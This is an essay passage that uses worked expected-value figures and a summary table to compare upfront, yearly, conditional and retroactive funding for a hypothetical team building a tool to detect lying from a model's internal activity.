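Suppose five interpretability researchers want $2 million from a donor over two years to build a tool that detects lying from a model's internal activity. They spend $1 million a year, or about $83,000 a month, on salaries and computing. The first year will show whether their method works, and there is a 40% chance that it does. If it works, they will use the second year to turn it into a tool that the donor values at $6 million. If not, a second year on the same method will produce nothing.

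The donor could pay the whole $2 million at the start as general support. If the team stuck to its method whatever happened, the donor's expected gain would be

0.4 × $6,000,000 − $2,000,000 = $400,000.

But a conscientious team would drop a failed method after a year and try something else. If its next idea were worth $1 million on average, the expected gain would rise to $1 million. If the next idea were worth more, general support would be the best of the four arrangements. General support therefore makes most sense for people whose second idea is likely to be good.

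Alternatively, the donor could pay $1 million, read the team's report after a year and renew the grant only if the method works. With honest reports, the donor expects to gain

0.4 × ($6,000,000 − $1,000,000) − $1,000,000 = $1,000,000.

If half of the teams with a failed method wrote a misleadingly hopeful report and got their second year, the gain would fall to $700,000. The team would also need savings to last until the funder decided. The Foresight Institute's guidelines allow 8 to 12 weeks for a decision, although its *Secure AI Grant* page gives a target of eight. A twelve-week wait would cost this team about $230,000.

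With a conditional grant, the donor could put the $2 million in escrow and release $800,000 at the start of each year. At the end of the year, a reviewer who charges $50,000 would check whether the team ran its planned experiments. If so, the team would get the other $200,000, even if the method had failed. The reviewer would also test the method on models the team has never seen, and the second year would go ahead only if it worked. If the reviewer is right about the method 90% of the time, the donor expects to gain about $670,000, but one in ten teams with a working method would lose its second year by mistake.

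The conditional grant does better here than yearly grants and reports only if more than about 55% of teams with a failed method would hide the failure. If the reviewer were right 95% of the time, the threshold would be about a third. These figures assume that every team does the work, so they leave out the value of discouraging superficial work, which matters more with an unfamiliar team.

Under retroactive funding, investors would pay the team $1 million for the first year and another $1 million if the method worked. If they want to earn 15% a year on average, the donor has to pay them about $4.5 million for each success, because those payments must also cover their losses on failures. That leaves the donor with an expected gain of about $600,000 after paying $50,000 for the judging. If investors thought there was a 10% chance that the donor wouldn't pay, they would want about $5 million.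 Either payment, for a single team, would be more than 200 times what Alexander promised to a market of 18 projects.

The table compares the four arrangements for this team. The costs cover choosing, checking and financing the work. They assume that a grantmaker costs $250,000 a year and handles $17 million to $33 million, in line with Hazell's estimate, and that checking a report costs up to $10,000 a year.

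| Arrangement | Cost per dollar of research | Exposure to gaming | Cash the team must find | Tolerance of failure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary grant, paid at the start | About 1 cent | The team can oversell its plan when it applies | None | High, because the team can change direction | From about two weeks to three months |
| Yearly discretionary grants with reports | 1–2 cents | The team can leave out bad results | Up to $230,000 while it waits for renewal | Depends on the grantmaker | As above, with another decision each year |
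| Conditional grant | About 6 cents | The team can aim at the test, though hidden models make this harder | $200,000 before each check, and more if the review is late | Good for a careful negative result, but a false fail ends the project | Slower, because both sides must agree on terms and wait for reviews |
| Retroactive funding | About 28 cents, nearly all of it the investors' return | The team can exaggerate to investors and then to judges | $2 million, from investors | Investors lose their money, and the team may struggle to find new ones | Work starts once investors agree, and the donor pays two years later |
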